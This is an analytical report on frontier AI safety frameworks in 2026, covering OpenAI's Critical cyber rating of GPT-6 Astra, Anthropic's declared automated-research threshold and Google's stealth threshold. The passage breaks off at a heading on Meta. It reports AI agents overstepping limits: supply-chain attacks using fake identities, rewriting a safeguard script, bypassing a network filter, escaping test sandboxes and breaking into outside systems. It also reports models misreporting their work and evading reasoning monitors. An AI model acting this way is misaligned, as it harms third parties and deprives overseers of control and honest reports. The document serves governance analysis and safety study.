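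The most direct evidence came from two long experiments on real software. OpenAI's experts watched for safety but could not give Astra any ideas, and Astra could use up to 64 helper agents. In one experiment, Astra took 29 hours to break out of a widely used browser and run commands on the computer running it. The experts then realised that the version tested lacked some of the protections in the public one, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack, which took another 12 hours. In the other experiment, Astra needed less than 12 hours to turn an ordinary user's access to a hardened operating system into full control.

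Irregular, the outside security firm, reported more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of the firm's 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and found serious flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But it never succeeded against a fully hardened target and solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

OpenAI could have used this evidence to avoid the designation. One browser and one operating system are not obviously "many" systems, and Irregular's results suggest that the best-defended targets were still out of reach. In February, OpenAI had settled a doubt about its own wording in its favour, but this time it accepted the stricter label. It also counted what Astra did with dozens of helpers as an ability of the model, although the framework leaves that question open. However, the label was easier to accept by then because OpenAI announced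 in the same post that its safeguards were good enough for release.

### The test for release

OpenAI may release a Critical model if its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. For Astra, staff described the safeguards in an internal report, the Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership decided that the safeguards met this standard. The public received a summary without the details that might help an attacker.

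OpenAI considered three kinds of disaster: an attack that spreads by itself through widely used software, disruption of critical infrastructure such as industrial control systems, and a break-in to the international financial system that costs billions of dollars. It does not publish how likely any of these would have to be for the safeguards to fall short. Readers of the system card can therefore see what OpenAI built and much of what it measured, but not by what margin Astra passed.

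The wording also allows very different results. In February, OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex even though hired testers had found several universal jailbreaks. A rule requiring, say, 2,000 hours of testing without finding one would have been crude, but outsiders could have used it to tell when a launch had to wait.

### Refusals, classifiers and limited access

Astra's training is the first layer of protection against malicious users. On OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. OpenAI ran the test without the classifiers that protect the public product. The comparison somewhat favours Astra, because OpenAI generated the prompts using attacking models told to break its earlier models, so Sol was likely to do badly. Half the prompts came from an attacking model that OpenAI had not used in Astra's training, which is some evidence that Astra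 had not just learned to recognise familiar tricks. About one prompt in twelve still got through, and a determined attacker can try many times.

Several classifiers form the next layer. Some scan Astra's internal calculations for suspicious patterns while it writes, and can hold back an answer until a second check determines whether it is harmful. Others sort conversations by topic and pass the risky ones to a slower model that applies OpenAI's detailed rules. Four private firms looked for jailbreaks that would get past these safeguards and leave Astra's hacking ability intact, and found none that met OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI's own automated search found new jailbreaks, which the company says it has dealt with. This looks like progress since February, though the comparison is rough without knowing how many hours the four firms spent.

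OpenAI also keeps Astra's most advanced cyber functions from ordinary customers, which greatly limits what the model will do for them. A small group of testers got access first, and vetted security workers were to follow through a program called Daybreak Blue.

| Type of request | Ordinary access | Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Write code that proves a flaw is exploitable | 2.4% completed | 92% completed |
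| Simulate an attack to test a system's defences | 7.4% completed | 76.9% completed |

The first row shows the restriction's drawback for defenders, who often need to prove that a flaw is dangerous before anyone will fix it. Astra will almost never help an ordinary customer do this. OpenAI admits that its safeguards cause more friction than it ultimately wants. The program also makes vetted accounts attractive to thieves, so individual members must turn on stronger account security before they can use it.

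### Monitoring that can stop a task

None of these layers deals well with an agent that starts doing something harmful during an innocent task. To catch this, OpenAI added a monitor that checks both Astra's private reasoning and its actions for signs that it is going beyond what the user asked. If the monitor detects something serious, it can pause or end the conversation. In ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding product, the user may be able to review what happened and let Astra continue.

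This is a real advance on OpenAI's internal monitoring in February, which reviewed actions only after a model had taken them. The new monitor works alongside the agent but does not approve each step in advance, so OpenAI warns that harm can occur before the monitor intervenes. The monitor has many chances to catch an agent that spends hours inventing a false identity, but it may have none to stop one that deletes a database with a single command. Codex has a second safeguard against some of these quick actions, called Auto-review, in which another model checks certain commands before they run outside the sandbox.

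The monitor's coverage also has gaps. Some software that customers build on Astra sends each request with nothing to link it to earlier ones. OpenAI can still check those requests and send an alert, but it can't piece together the whole task or pause it automatically.

Inside the company, the equivalent monitor covers all of Astra's work with tools and alerts staff who can stop it. Before employees may use a model based on Astra as a coding agent, the model must also pass alignment tests, which check whether it stays within its instructions. Even then, its first release is limited. The hypothetical company in the first section needed a rule like this. OpenAI says the framework requires internal safeguards because of Astra's cyber ability and its "ability to act autonomously". OpenAI insisted on the same two conditions in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, and this time it accepted that Astra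 met both.

Some evidence suggests that the designation itself made a difference. On 22 September OpenAI released two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which it rated High and gave the safeguards it had used for the GPT-5.6 models instead of Astra's. OpenAI therefore matched protections to each model's level, as its framework says it should, even though the models were closely related and released within one month. Cost could be part of the reason, because the new monitoring uses a lot of computing power and would raise the cost of running a cheap model by a larger proportion.

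The levels, however, depend on a model's abilities, not its behaviour. In one test, OpenAI left messages on a simulated notice board urging agents to take actions such as disclosing private data. GPT-6 Sol followed the instructions in 11% of the runs in which it found the board, and Astra never did. Sol still got the lighter safeguards, which is reasonable as long as it really is much less able than Astra to do damage.

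### Why the alignment tests disagree

OpenAI's main evidence that Astra would stay within its instructions came from a test based on the Hugging Face break-in. The company took the hardest tasks from ExploitGym, the test its agents had been taking in July, and added decoy services that held the answer but were not part of the task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the decoys in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. Both models ran without the safeguards that protect the public product. OpenAI had not trained Astra on decoys like these, though it had penalised cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks. It cautions that a test with two planted services provides limited evidence about other situations.

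OpenAI also replayed 54,218 tasks its staff had given to coding agents. Its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. In one case, a user wanted to release unreviewed emergency changes, and Astra rewrote the script meant to prevent this. Astra's rate is low, about one task in 1,600, but a company that ran a million such tasks could expect more than 600 serious flags.

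On 28 September the UK AI Security Institute published a much less comforting result. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) switched off the cyber classifiers on a pre-release version of Astra and gave it hard hacking tasks in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. A supply-chain attack reaches its victim through software the victim relies on, and here that software belonged to outside developers who had nothing to do with the task. In some runs Astra created fake identities to deceive the developers, or contributed harmless code first so that they would trust its malicious code later.

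Astra completed a supply chain attack in 29.2% of runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 never did.

| | Decoy test | Supply-chain test |
|---|---|---|
| Who ran it | OpenAI | UK AI Security Institute |
| Forbidden target | Services planted near the assigned one | Outsiders' software on a simulated internet |
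| What counted as a failure | A substantial attempt to attack a decoy | A complete attack |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56% | 6.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 29.2% |

The cyber safeguards were off in both tests, so their absence can't explain the difference. The institute's test wasn't simply harsher either, because Sol did much better in it than in OpenAI's.

Skill is probably part of the answer. Attacking a decoy was about as hard as one of the easier ExploitGym tasks, so Sol could do it whenever it was willing. A supply-chain attack takes many steps, and a weaker model may fail or give up before finishing. The type of temptation may matter too. Taking the answer from a decoy looks like cheating, which OpenAI had penalised in training, whereas attacking someone else's software to solve the assigned problem may look to the model more like determination.

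Unclear instructions also contributed. Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the older models never did. It received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes took this as approval even after noting that the reply was probably automatic. In what seems to be an earlier run of the same test, the system card reports that Astra misbehaved in 60 of 499 runs (about 12%) when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled out using it more clearly. The 12% rate is well below 29.2%, so the result seems to depend heavily on the setup, and neither figure is a good estimate of how often Astra would misbehave for a customer.

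Astra may also have attacked because it had noticed that the targets were fake. Other AI systems played every website and developer in the simulation, and Astra sometimes spotted their mistakes. The result is much less worrying if Astra attacks only when it correctly believes that nothing is real. But the institute points out that models from other companies have attacked real systems after wrongly deciding they were simulated. Awareness of testing also weakens reassuring results. Apollo Research, which had three days with Astra, found signs of this awareness in at least 41% of its samples and concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence in either direction.

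The system card for Astra includes the institute's early results, so OpenAI had them when it released the model. It was relying on the other layers to stop an attack that it knew Astra might attempt. This is defensible, because the institute agrees that OpenAI's standard safeguards are meant to block this behaviour, and a monitor should catch a slow attack with many steps. But OpenAI also reports that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute expects that sandboxes and monitoring may be needed as well as good behaviour by the model, though it warns that both could become less reliable as models improve.

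### The September pause

The Press Trust of India reported in September that, despite OpenAI's stricter controls on training, an agent got past a filter meant to keep it off the internet on 20 September and asked an outside chatbot a question. The new monitoring flagged it, and OpenAI stopped the run. By 25 September the company had said it would also pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models until it was confident it had additional safeguards.

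The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites. Help Net Security reports that, in the same week, Australia's prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government portal for health statistics and opened files that were not public. OpenAI therefore had several reasons to stop, including public embarrassment.

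OpenAI also had a stronger reason to pause under the framework than it had in July. If the affected models were Critical, the agent's getting past the network filter showed that one of the safeguards required during development had failed. OpenAI could have argued that another safeguard, the monitor, had worked as intended, and that stopping one run was enough. The framework does not specify how many safeguards may fail before work must stop. OpenAI chose a much broader pause than the framework clearly required, which counts in the company's favour but does not show that it paused because of the framework.

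Customers could still use Astra. On 29 September, OpenAI launched dots, agents built on Astra that run continuously and handle recurring work without waiting for instructions. OpenAI restricted its own work but kept selling, the reverse of withholding an agent from customers while using it freely internally. That makes some sense, since customers used a finished model behind several layers of protection, while the models in training were newer and less predictable.

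OpenAI now trains its most capable models without live internet access. If this isolation works better than the filter did, it removes the route the agent used on 20 September.

### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October and build it into ChatGPT and Codex. On 28 September, the day the UK institute published its findings about the existing Astra, the company said it had shelved the release. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the new model deceived people more often than its predecessor in internal tests. It sometimes gave an inaccurate account of what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back.

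Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said GPT-6.1 "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation", and also mentioned how it reported its work to users. That bar does not match any capability threshold in the framework, because those thresholds measure how much damage a model could do, and GPT-6.1 failed because of how it behaved.

The framework could still have justified holding GPT-6.1 back. If the model was at least as good at hacking as Astra, it was presumably Critical too, and OpenAI would have had to show that its safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk from the model's own unauthorised actions. The company calls good alignment its main protection against them and treats monitoring as a backup, so a successor that behaved worse would have undermined the main part of that argument. But Jain spoke of a general standard for releases and a trade-off,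 and OpenAI had not published a threshold for either failing. Outsiders cannot tell how far short the model fell, or whether a slightly better one would have been released.

Withholding GPT-6.1 is one of the clearest cases so far of a company holding back a model because the company could not yet trust it. OpenAI gave up a planned launch shortly before its annual developer conference, when a new model would have been most useful to it. OpenAI also had commercial reasons to wait. Customers who give an agent hours of unsupervised work need an honest account of what it did, so the failings that made GPT-6.1 dangerous also made it a worse product. The company was under heavy scrutiny too, and its chief executive had called for slower AI development earlier that month.

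The launch of dots a day later suggests that the bar allows milder versions of the same problem. In OpenAI's tests, dots given a series of related tasks sometimes exceeded their permission in moderate ways, such as carrying information from one task into an unrelated one. The share of runs with such a violation rose from 8.6% to 19.7% when the company increased the number of tasks in the middle of the series from five to ten. OpenAI saw no severe violations. An agent that works continuously will face much longer series.

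Jain described the bar as particularly high for models that OpenAI releases to users, which implies a lower bar for models used only by its staff. An agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work could do at least as much harm on OpenAI's network, where it might have access to research code and to the systems that train other models. OpenAI requires alignment tests and a safety review before employees use a model like this. But it has not published the standard a model must meet for internal use either, so outsiders cannot tell whether a model that was unfit for customers in September was still considered safe enough to help build the next one.

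## Anthropic declares its automated research threshold met

Anthropic's policy contains a capability threshold for AI that speeds up the building of its own successors. On 10 November 2026, nine days before its shares began trading, Anthropic told investors that it had met this threshold. It based the finding on models it expected to build, not on any it already had. The policy's firmest duties apply to particular models, so the declaration may not have required Anthropic to change anything that day. Anthropic was slowing down anyway, and it announced the details on 30 November.

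### Two routes to the threshold

Faster AI research could bring every other danger sooner and leave less time to prepare, which is why Anthropic gives it a threshold of its own. The company considers the threshold met in either of two cases:

1. Its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five.
2. AI progress has become dramatically faster, probably because AI is automating the research.

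Anthropic can try to test a single model for the first. The second depends on the pace of progress across several models. Anthropic must observe or expect progress at double the normal rate. It compares the new rate with the one it would expect if AI contributed little to research, and with the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. It must be plausible that automation, rather than extra staff or computing power, caused a substantial part of the doubling. The trend must also look likely to lead to even faster progress.

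Doubling the rate of AI progress is harder than it sounds, because yearly gains multiply. In the policy's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and methods that are three times as efficient, for a combined ninefold gain. Two such years bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), so the rate has doubled when a single year brings that much. An 18-fold gain in a year would be only about 1.3 times the normal rate.

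If computing power still grew only threefold in that year, better methods would have to supply the remaining factor of 27, which is normally three years' worth of improvement. Anthropic therefore warns that doubling researchers' productivity is not the same as doubling progress. A company could double every researcher's output and still be well short of the threshold.

### A definition that changed twice

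Anthropic revised the definition in April and again in July. It described the April revision as mostly clarification, with some substantive changes to match what it had originally meant.

In its July revision, Anthropic decided that AI tools would not meet the threshold if they only kept progress from slowing. Suppose that progress was ninefold last year and would have fallen to threefold this year without AI tools, but the tools keep it at ninefold. Progress is then twice as fast as it would have been without them, since a ninefold gain equals two successive threefold gains, but no faster than last year. Anthropic excluded this case because such a trend might simply continue instead of accelerating. It said that the threshold was meant to detect the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems at an increasing pace, and that the threshold had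 "proven difficult to operationalize".

The reasoning is sound, but the change ruled out one way of reaching the threshold shortly before Anthropic had to judge a very close case. In its August Risk Report, Anthropic put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2". *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) says that METR, which saw the unredacted report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's own figures. In the policy's example, that factor would give a 76-fold gain instead of an 81-fold one.

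The July revision therefore deserves some of the suspicion that critics directed at the security edit before Claude Opus 4. But four months later, Anthropic declared the threshold met under the narrower definition. If it had narrowed the definition to avoid that finding, the change had little effect.

### From "may" to "have"

The finding emerged over about two weeks, mostly through changes to one paragraph of Anthropic's share prospectus.

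| Date | Document | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|---|
| 26 October | Prospectus | It might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened |
| 2 November | First amendment | It "may imminently meet" the threshold, and had failed to spot an acceleration in time before |
| 9 November | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | That model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
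| 10 November | Second amendment | It had met the threshold |

The first amendment also contained a sentence saying that Anthropic had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. As Zinner points out, the company removed that sentence from the second amendment.

The last two rows of the table can both be true, because the system card covers one model, Anthropic's newest release at the time, while the finding in the second amendment is "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". Anthropic must also have used the second route, since it wrote in the system card that Mythos 5.2 did not seem close to replacing its research staff.

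Relying on expectation makes sense for this threshold because a benchmark can show that progress has sped up only after researchers have built the faster-improving models. Anthropic admits that much of its evidence consists of such "lagging indicators". If it had waited to measure a doubling, it might have learned of the speedup only when the next generation of models was already helping to develop the one after it.

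But a forecast is harder for outsiders to check than a measurement. In the filing, Anthropic did not identify the future models or say how much acceleration it expected from them and when. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic's redactions also removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including forecasts for future models.

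Anthropic had announced its first use of the ASL-3 safeguards with a long public report, but two days after the filing, Zinner found no separate announcement of this finding in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. Anthropic may have disclosed the finding more because of the law than because of its policy, since a company can be liable for misleading investors in a prospectus.

In the same documents, Anthropic warned that it might "lose visibility" into parts of its own work, to the point where people would struggle to understand and control them. It also wrote that it did not currently expect to be able to let Claude safely design and create new frontier models without meaningful human oversight, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, which cites a TechCrunch report. Anthropic was considering an update to its policy to keep people in control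 of that work. The update would apparently tighten the policy, although a company invites suspicion when it rewrites a rule just as it reaches the threshold.

### What the declaration set off

Anthropic's plan for this threshold includes ambitious research on security, central logs of all critical AI development, and regular tests of how its models behave. According to a footnote in the policy, the plan summarises commitments made elsewhere in the document and adds no new ones. Most of these commitments are non-binding goals from the Frontier Safety Roadmap, which Anthropic was supposed to be pursuing already.

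The firmer duties are the outside review of a heavily redacted Risk Report and the delays in Appendix A. Both depend on a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic has judged to be over the threshold. A Risk Report has to cover models in use, so a model that Anthropic only expects to build cannot trigger the review. Appendix A can apply to a model that Anthropic "will imminently develop", but it requires a delay only under the conditions about competitors described earlier.

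There is a case for a broader reading, because the threshold's second route measures the pace of progress, which is not a property of any one model. Anthropic also wrote that the threshold is meant to reflect its definition of highly capable models. On this reading, the models already driving the acceleration, probably including Mythos 5.2, count as highly capable once the company declares the threshold met.

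The narrower reading fits the text better, because the definition concerns whether a particular model crosses the threshold. Anthropic seems to read it that way too. It assessed Mythos 5.2 separately, found that the model had not crossed the threshold, and did not base its determination on current models. A threshold met by expectation therefore probably does not trigger the outside review or, on its own, a delay.

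This largely defeats the purpose of acting on expectations. Anthropic gets an early warning, but the main duties wait until it has the model and decides that it qualifies. Suppose Anthropic finishes such a model in March and uses it for research. It must publish its own analysis within 30 days of determining that the model is significantly riskier than those already covered, but the next full Risk Report could be months away. Outside reviewers would receive that report within a week of the board receiving it, and Anthropic would ask them to comment within another 30 days. Unless the Long-Term Benefit Trust asked for a review sooner, the model might speed up its successor's development for much of the year before any required outside review appeared.

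On either reading, Anthropic's next Risk Report, due by February 2027 if the company keeps to its schedule, must discuss whether it has crossed the threshold and, where relevant, whether it meets the safeguards it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic has not promised to meet those safeguards, which include controls that even the chief executive could not get around and a strong argument that the models have no dangerous goals. The evidence for that argument would have to meet very high standards, because by then AI systems might be doing much of the research behind the risk assessment and could manipulate the results.

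The Financial Times reported just before the share sale that Anthropic had activated part of its policy. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a short AI-written article in Swedish based on the newspaper's headline and introduction, does not identify the part. It was almost certainly the automated research threshold, which Anthropic had just told investors it had met. In the filing, Anthropic was still "evaluating the implications" of its finding and named no resulting safeguards, although "activated" suggests that new ones came into force, as they did with ASL-3 in 2025.

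### The measures of 30 November

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the slowdown in an essay. The company had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text and other data. Amodei said that no safety incident had prompted the decision and that the company would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress by January, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

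Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that Anthropic also held back the general release of some frontier models until it could better detect and prevent misuse. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic would now wait 14 days before using that model for research meant to make later models more capable.

The company used the delay to work on its defences. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to security, alignment, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others, including senior technical leaders. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* describes new, highly restricted computing clusters for Anthropic's most sensitive models, and a plan to replace outside software with the company's own. Anthropic had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That number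 is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the issues were, but it suggests that the November start would have come before the systems were adequately secured.

| Measure | Whether the policy required it |
|---|---|
| Delay pretraining by at least six weeks | Almost certainly not |
| Hold back general release of some models | Not unless their safeguards fell below the ASL-3 standard |
| Wait 14 days before using a new model to improve others | No |
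| Move staff to security, alignment and monitoring | No, though the work serves goals in Anthropic's plan |

Appendix A is the only part of the policy that could have required the delay. One route to a required delay depends on clear evidence that no competitor will soon match Anthropic. Amodei called six weeks substantial because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart, and a gap that small makes such evidence unlikely. The other route, which depends on all the relevant competitors having strong safety measures, seems even less likely to apply. The measures fit better with the line Anthropic added in April about considering other pauses, though that line does not require any.

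The dates also suggest that the declaration did not cause the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical essay by a software developer, reports that Anthropic said in its 26 October prospectus that it had "recently" chosen to delay pretraining a new model "for more than a month". If this is the same delay, as its length and purpose indicate, Anthropic decided on it at least two weeks before it declared the threshold met. It may have expected to meet the threshold and acted early, as it had done with ASL-3.

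The Straits Times reports that Anthropic also postponed the full internal deployment of a frontier model. This could matter more than the hold on releases, because the company in the first section was tempted to keep an agent from customers while using it for research. Of these measures, only a limit on internal use would address that temptation directly.

### How much a two-week wait slows things down

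The 14-day rule targets the loop in which each new model speeds up work on the next. Its effect depends on how much better the new model is at research than the old one. As an invented example, suppose a company finishes a model every 90 days and each makes its research 20% faster than the one before. During a 14-day wait, staff using the older model get about as much done as they would in 11.7 days with the new one, so they lose a little over two days.

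| Length of wait | Days lost if the new model makes research 20% faster | Days lost if it makes research twice as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 | 7 |
| 60 days | 10 | 30 |
| 90 days | 15 | 45 |

A 14-day wait therefore slows progress only a little under ordinary conditions. It slows progress more as models become more useful for research, which is a good property in a rule meant to prevent runaway progress. Amodei wants the law to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days on every frontier developer, and said Anthropic might lengthen its own. The difference between 14 days and 60 roughly indicates how much delay Anthropic is willing to accept while its rivals accept none.

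The rule may be more useful for giving Anthropic two weeks to observe a model before the model starts work on its successor. OpenAI took eight days to receive the alert that led it to discover its agents' attack on Hugging Face, so two weeks could be long enough to notice something similar. But staff can use the model for safety and security work during the wait, as soon as Anthropic approves it for internal use, and an agent can escape during a security task as easily as during any other. The rule slows capability growth, but containment still depends on how well the model is monitored and isolated.

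The company also decides which research counts as safety work. A better way to train a model to follow instructions, for example, could make it both safer and more capable. Anthropic calls the rule an experiment, and the experiment will probably be hardest to judge where safety and capabilities research overlap.

### The critics and Anthropic's answer

The essay in Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic can verify the delay. Outsiders did not see the original November date, they will not see pretraining begin, and Anthropic alone decides when its safeguards are good enough. The author believes the schedule did change, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. But investors learned only that the delay was longer than a month, and a company could create such a delay on paper by choosing an early starting date. Publishing the planned date in advance would have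 removed most of this doubt.

The essay also argues that the delay did Anthropic little harm. Mythos 5.2 and its companion, Fable 5.2, came out on 9 November, ten days before the shares began trading. Amodei had written in October that holding back an earlier Mythos model from February to June probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk" of a lead of several months. This delay was much shorter, at six weeks. Anthropic's shares rose on the morning of the announcement, but the essay concedes that this is poor evidence that investors thought the delay did little harm, because index funds had to buy the stock that day. Anthropic had warned in its prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and cost it revenue, so the company at least regarded the harm as real.

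Others object to the research itself. On 18 November the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangers from AI, published a statement condemning Anthropic for pursuing recursive self-improvement. According to Techkoll, the signatories included the psychologist Steven Pinker and Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf, and the statement called for limits on Anthropic's political influence. Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, accused the company's leaders of warning the public about uncontrollable systems while privately telling potential investors that self-improvement was their competitive advantage.

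Anthropic made part of that pitch in public. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) reads the prospectus as a plan built around "closing the loop" (recursive self-improvement), with a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. He also concluded that Anthropic would not slow frontier development unilaterally. The measures of 30 November qualify that conclusion, since Anthropic announced them without waiting for anyone else, but they don't refute it, because a six-week delay is compatible with trying to reach recursive self-improvement first.

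Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that a leading company can pull others towards better safety practices because they compete with it for staff and customers, but acknowledges that being ahead also speeds up the field. He still considers a full stop "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build the technology first, its benefits are large, and he believes developers can make it safe if they slow down enough. He opposes leaving companies to regulate themselves and wants regulators to be able to block the training or deployment of models that fail safety requirements.

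On this view, Anthropic's voluntary steps show that such rules are practical and make it easier to ask for a law that binds everyone. That is a reasonable use of a small delay, whether or not the delay made Anthropic's models safe, but it depends on other companies or governments following. If they do not, then in January Anthropic will face the same pressure that led it to give up its pledge to pause.

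Amodei adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it could not build AI safely. Mowshowitz, replying as thezvi, objects that Amodei does not explain why he thinks safe development is possible or how he would find out that he was wrong. The 2023 pledge had at least tied a pause to written conditions, whereas Amodei's promise leaves the company's leaders to decide whether there is reason to stop. Those leaders have told investors that they may be losing track of parts of the work.

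## Google, Meta and xAI: frameworks and how they were applied

Anthropic told investors that it had met a threshold, and OpenAI announced when it rated a model High or Critical. Google, Meta and xAI also revised their safety frameworks in 2026, but their thresholds have drawn much less attention. The three frameworks differ most in how precisely they define the dangers from agents.

| | Google | Meta | xAI |
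|---|---|---|---|
| Current version | 3.1, April 2026 | 2, April 2026 | June 2026 |
| Cyberattacks | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add severe expected harm | An undetected attack on a company network, or a working exploit for a critical flaw in popular software | Named as a risk, with no published threshold |
| Automated AI research | Much faster AI progress, or full automation of any Google team that improves AI | The work of a senior research engineer, or much faster AI progress | No threshold |
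| Loss of control | Enough stealth that Google cannot rule out the model seriously undermining human control | Evading or disabling monitors without detection | Named as a risk, with no published threshold |
| Main promise | Release only after an internal body accepts the risk | Deploy only if safeguards cut the risk to "moderate or lower" | Develop, release or use a model only if the risk is acceptable |

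### Google's threshold for stealth

Google sets two main kinds of threshold: critical capability levels, at which a model without safeguards could cause severe harm, and tracked capability levels, at which it could cause significant but lesser harm. Google also sets alert thresholds just below the critical levels to warn that a model may soon reach one.

Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google will release a model to customers after it has reached a critical or tracked level only if "the appropriate governance function" finds the remaining risk acceptable. Google does not name that body or define acceptable risk. For misuse, reviewers may also count it in a model's favour that rivals offer equally capable models with weaker safeguards. In *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the newsletter frontierrisk judged the new version an improvement, but called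 its governance section thin and noted how much it relies on Google's own judgement. Google's promise to governments is weaker, since it only "aims to" share information with them, and only when a model at a critical level poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety.

Google's rules are looser for internal use. It requires safeguards against cyber misuse for external release, but not for internal use or further development. For automated research and stealth, it also requires safeguards for "high-risk" internal deployment, such as using a model to build internal security infrastructure. Google never has to stop training because a monitor is unfinished. It must secure a model's weights to continue development, but it can accept weaker security than it recommends if that matches what others apply to similar models.

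The stealth threshold matters most for agents. A model reaches it when it understands its situation and evades basic oversight well enough that Google cannot rule out a serious loss of human control. In February, OpenAI resolved a similar doubt in GPT-5.3-Codex's favor, but Google's threshold covers cases of doubt, so an inconclusive test should count against the model. Once a model reaches the threshold, Google will assess the risk periodically and add safeguards if internal use would otherwise be too dangerous.

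### Gemini 4 Argon and the word "approaching"

Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced Google's new model for coding, office work and cyber defence in *Gemini 4 Argon* on 30 September 2026. Engadget's *Google's first Gemini 4 model is 'Argon'* reports that the first outside users were members of the Fairwind program, which serves governments and trusted partners. The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon* reports that Google limited access because of the model's cyber abilities and was still adjusting its guardrails. Google was also taking part in the US government's voluntary process for pre-release access, so it is hard to credit the framework alone with the staged release.

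Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) followed in October. Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Gemini 4 Argon*, quotes its central finding that Google "cannot rule out the unmitigated model approaching" three thresholds: the critical levels for cyberattacks and biological weapons, and the tracked level for stealth.

It is unclear what "approaching" commits Google to. An earlier model had already reached the cyber alert threshold but not the critical level, according to ConductAtlas' copy of the *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*. A model at the alert threshold is already approaching the critical level, so the sentence about Argon could mean that it has the same formal status as the earlier model. It could also be a precautionary designation that Google does not call one. The wording is stranger for stealth, because Google cannot rule out that Argon is approaching the point where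 Google cannot rule out a serious loss of control. Mowshowitz also found the report's table of thresholds confusing.

The ambiguity matters for internal use. Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet's most advanced model yet* quotes Google's plan to give Argon to trusted defenders and its own teams "without cyber guardrails". The cyber threshold allows this internally. But Google lists building internal security infrastructure as an example of high-risk deployment, and some of those teams may use Argon for that. The governance body must accept the risk before that work starts if Argon has reached the stealth threshold, but the framework does not clearly require approval if Argon is only approaching it.

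Google responded to the danger by building a platform for monitoring agents and handling alerts, and by publishing an assessment of the risk of losing control of its models. It considers monitoring a model's written reasoning one of its most effective techniques, and avoids training against its monitors so that the reasoning stays informative. However, Argon could often defeat this kind of monitoring when it had an incentive to, although this hurt its performance on hard tasks. Google was clearer about automated research. It found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" and that people were still involved in the parts AI was taking over.

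Google's reporting has improved since spring 2025, when people could use a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro before its model card appeared. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), as updated on 9 May, postponed the detailed technical report until the 2.5 series was generally available. For its next major model, Google published a separate framework report, the *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report*. But the current framework does not require Google to publish the results of its assessments, only to carry one out before a new frontier model's first external release, with a possible exemption for small groups of trusted testers. A late card would therefore not break the framework, and the long report on Argon goes beyond what it requires.

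### How Google's test incident came to light

According to Engadget, The Wall Street Journal reported in September that Gemini models had escaped their testing environment and hacked three companies. The incident happened in May, and Google confirmed it only after the newspaper's report. OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face much more quickly, though Hugging Face had already announced the intrusion.

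Google's framework does not promise to tell the public about such incidents, so the delay does not show that Google broke it. Google may also have taken time to understand what had happened, as Anthropic apparently did with some of its own breaches. But for about four months, outsiders judging the new framework lacked some of the most relevant evidence about Google's containment.

The framework also did little to govern the test itself. It defines internal deployment as releasing a model to employees for internal use, which probably doesn't cover testing an unfinished model. OpenAI's framework had a similar gap. When Google announced Argon, it listed stronger sandboxes among its priorities, so it may have learned the practical lesson but not yet updated its framework.

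### Meta's "Stop" becomes "Develop with Mitigations"

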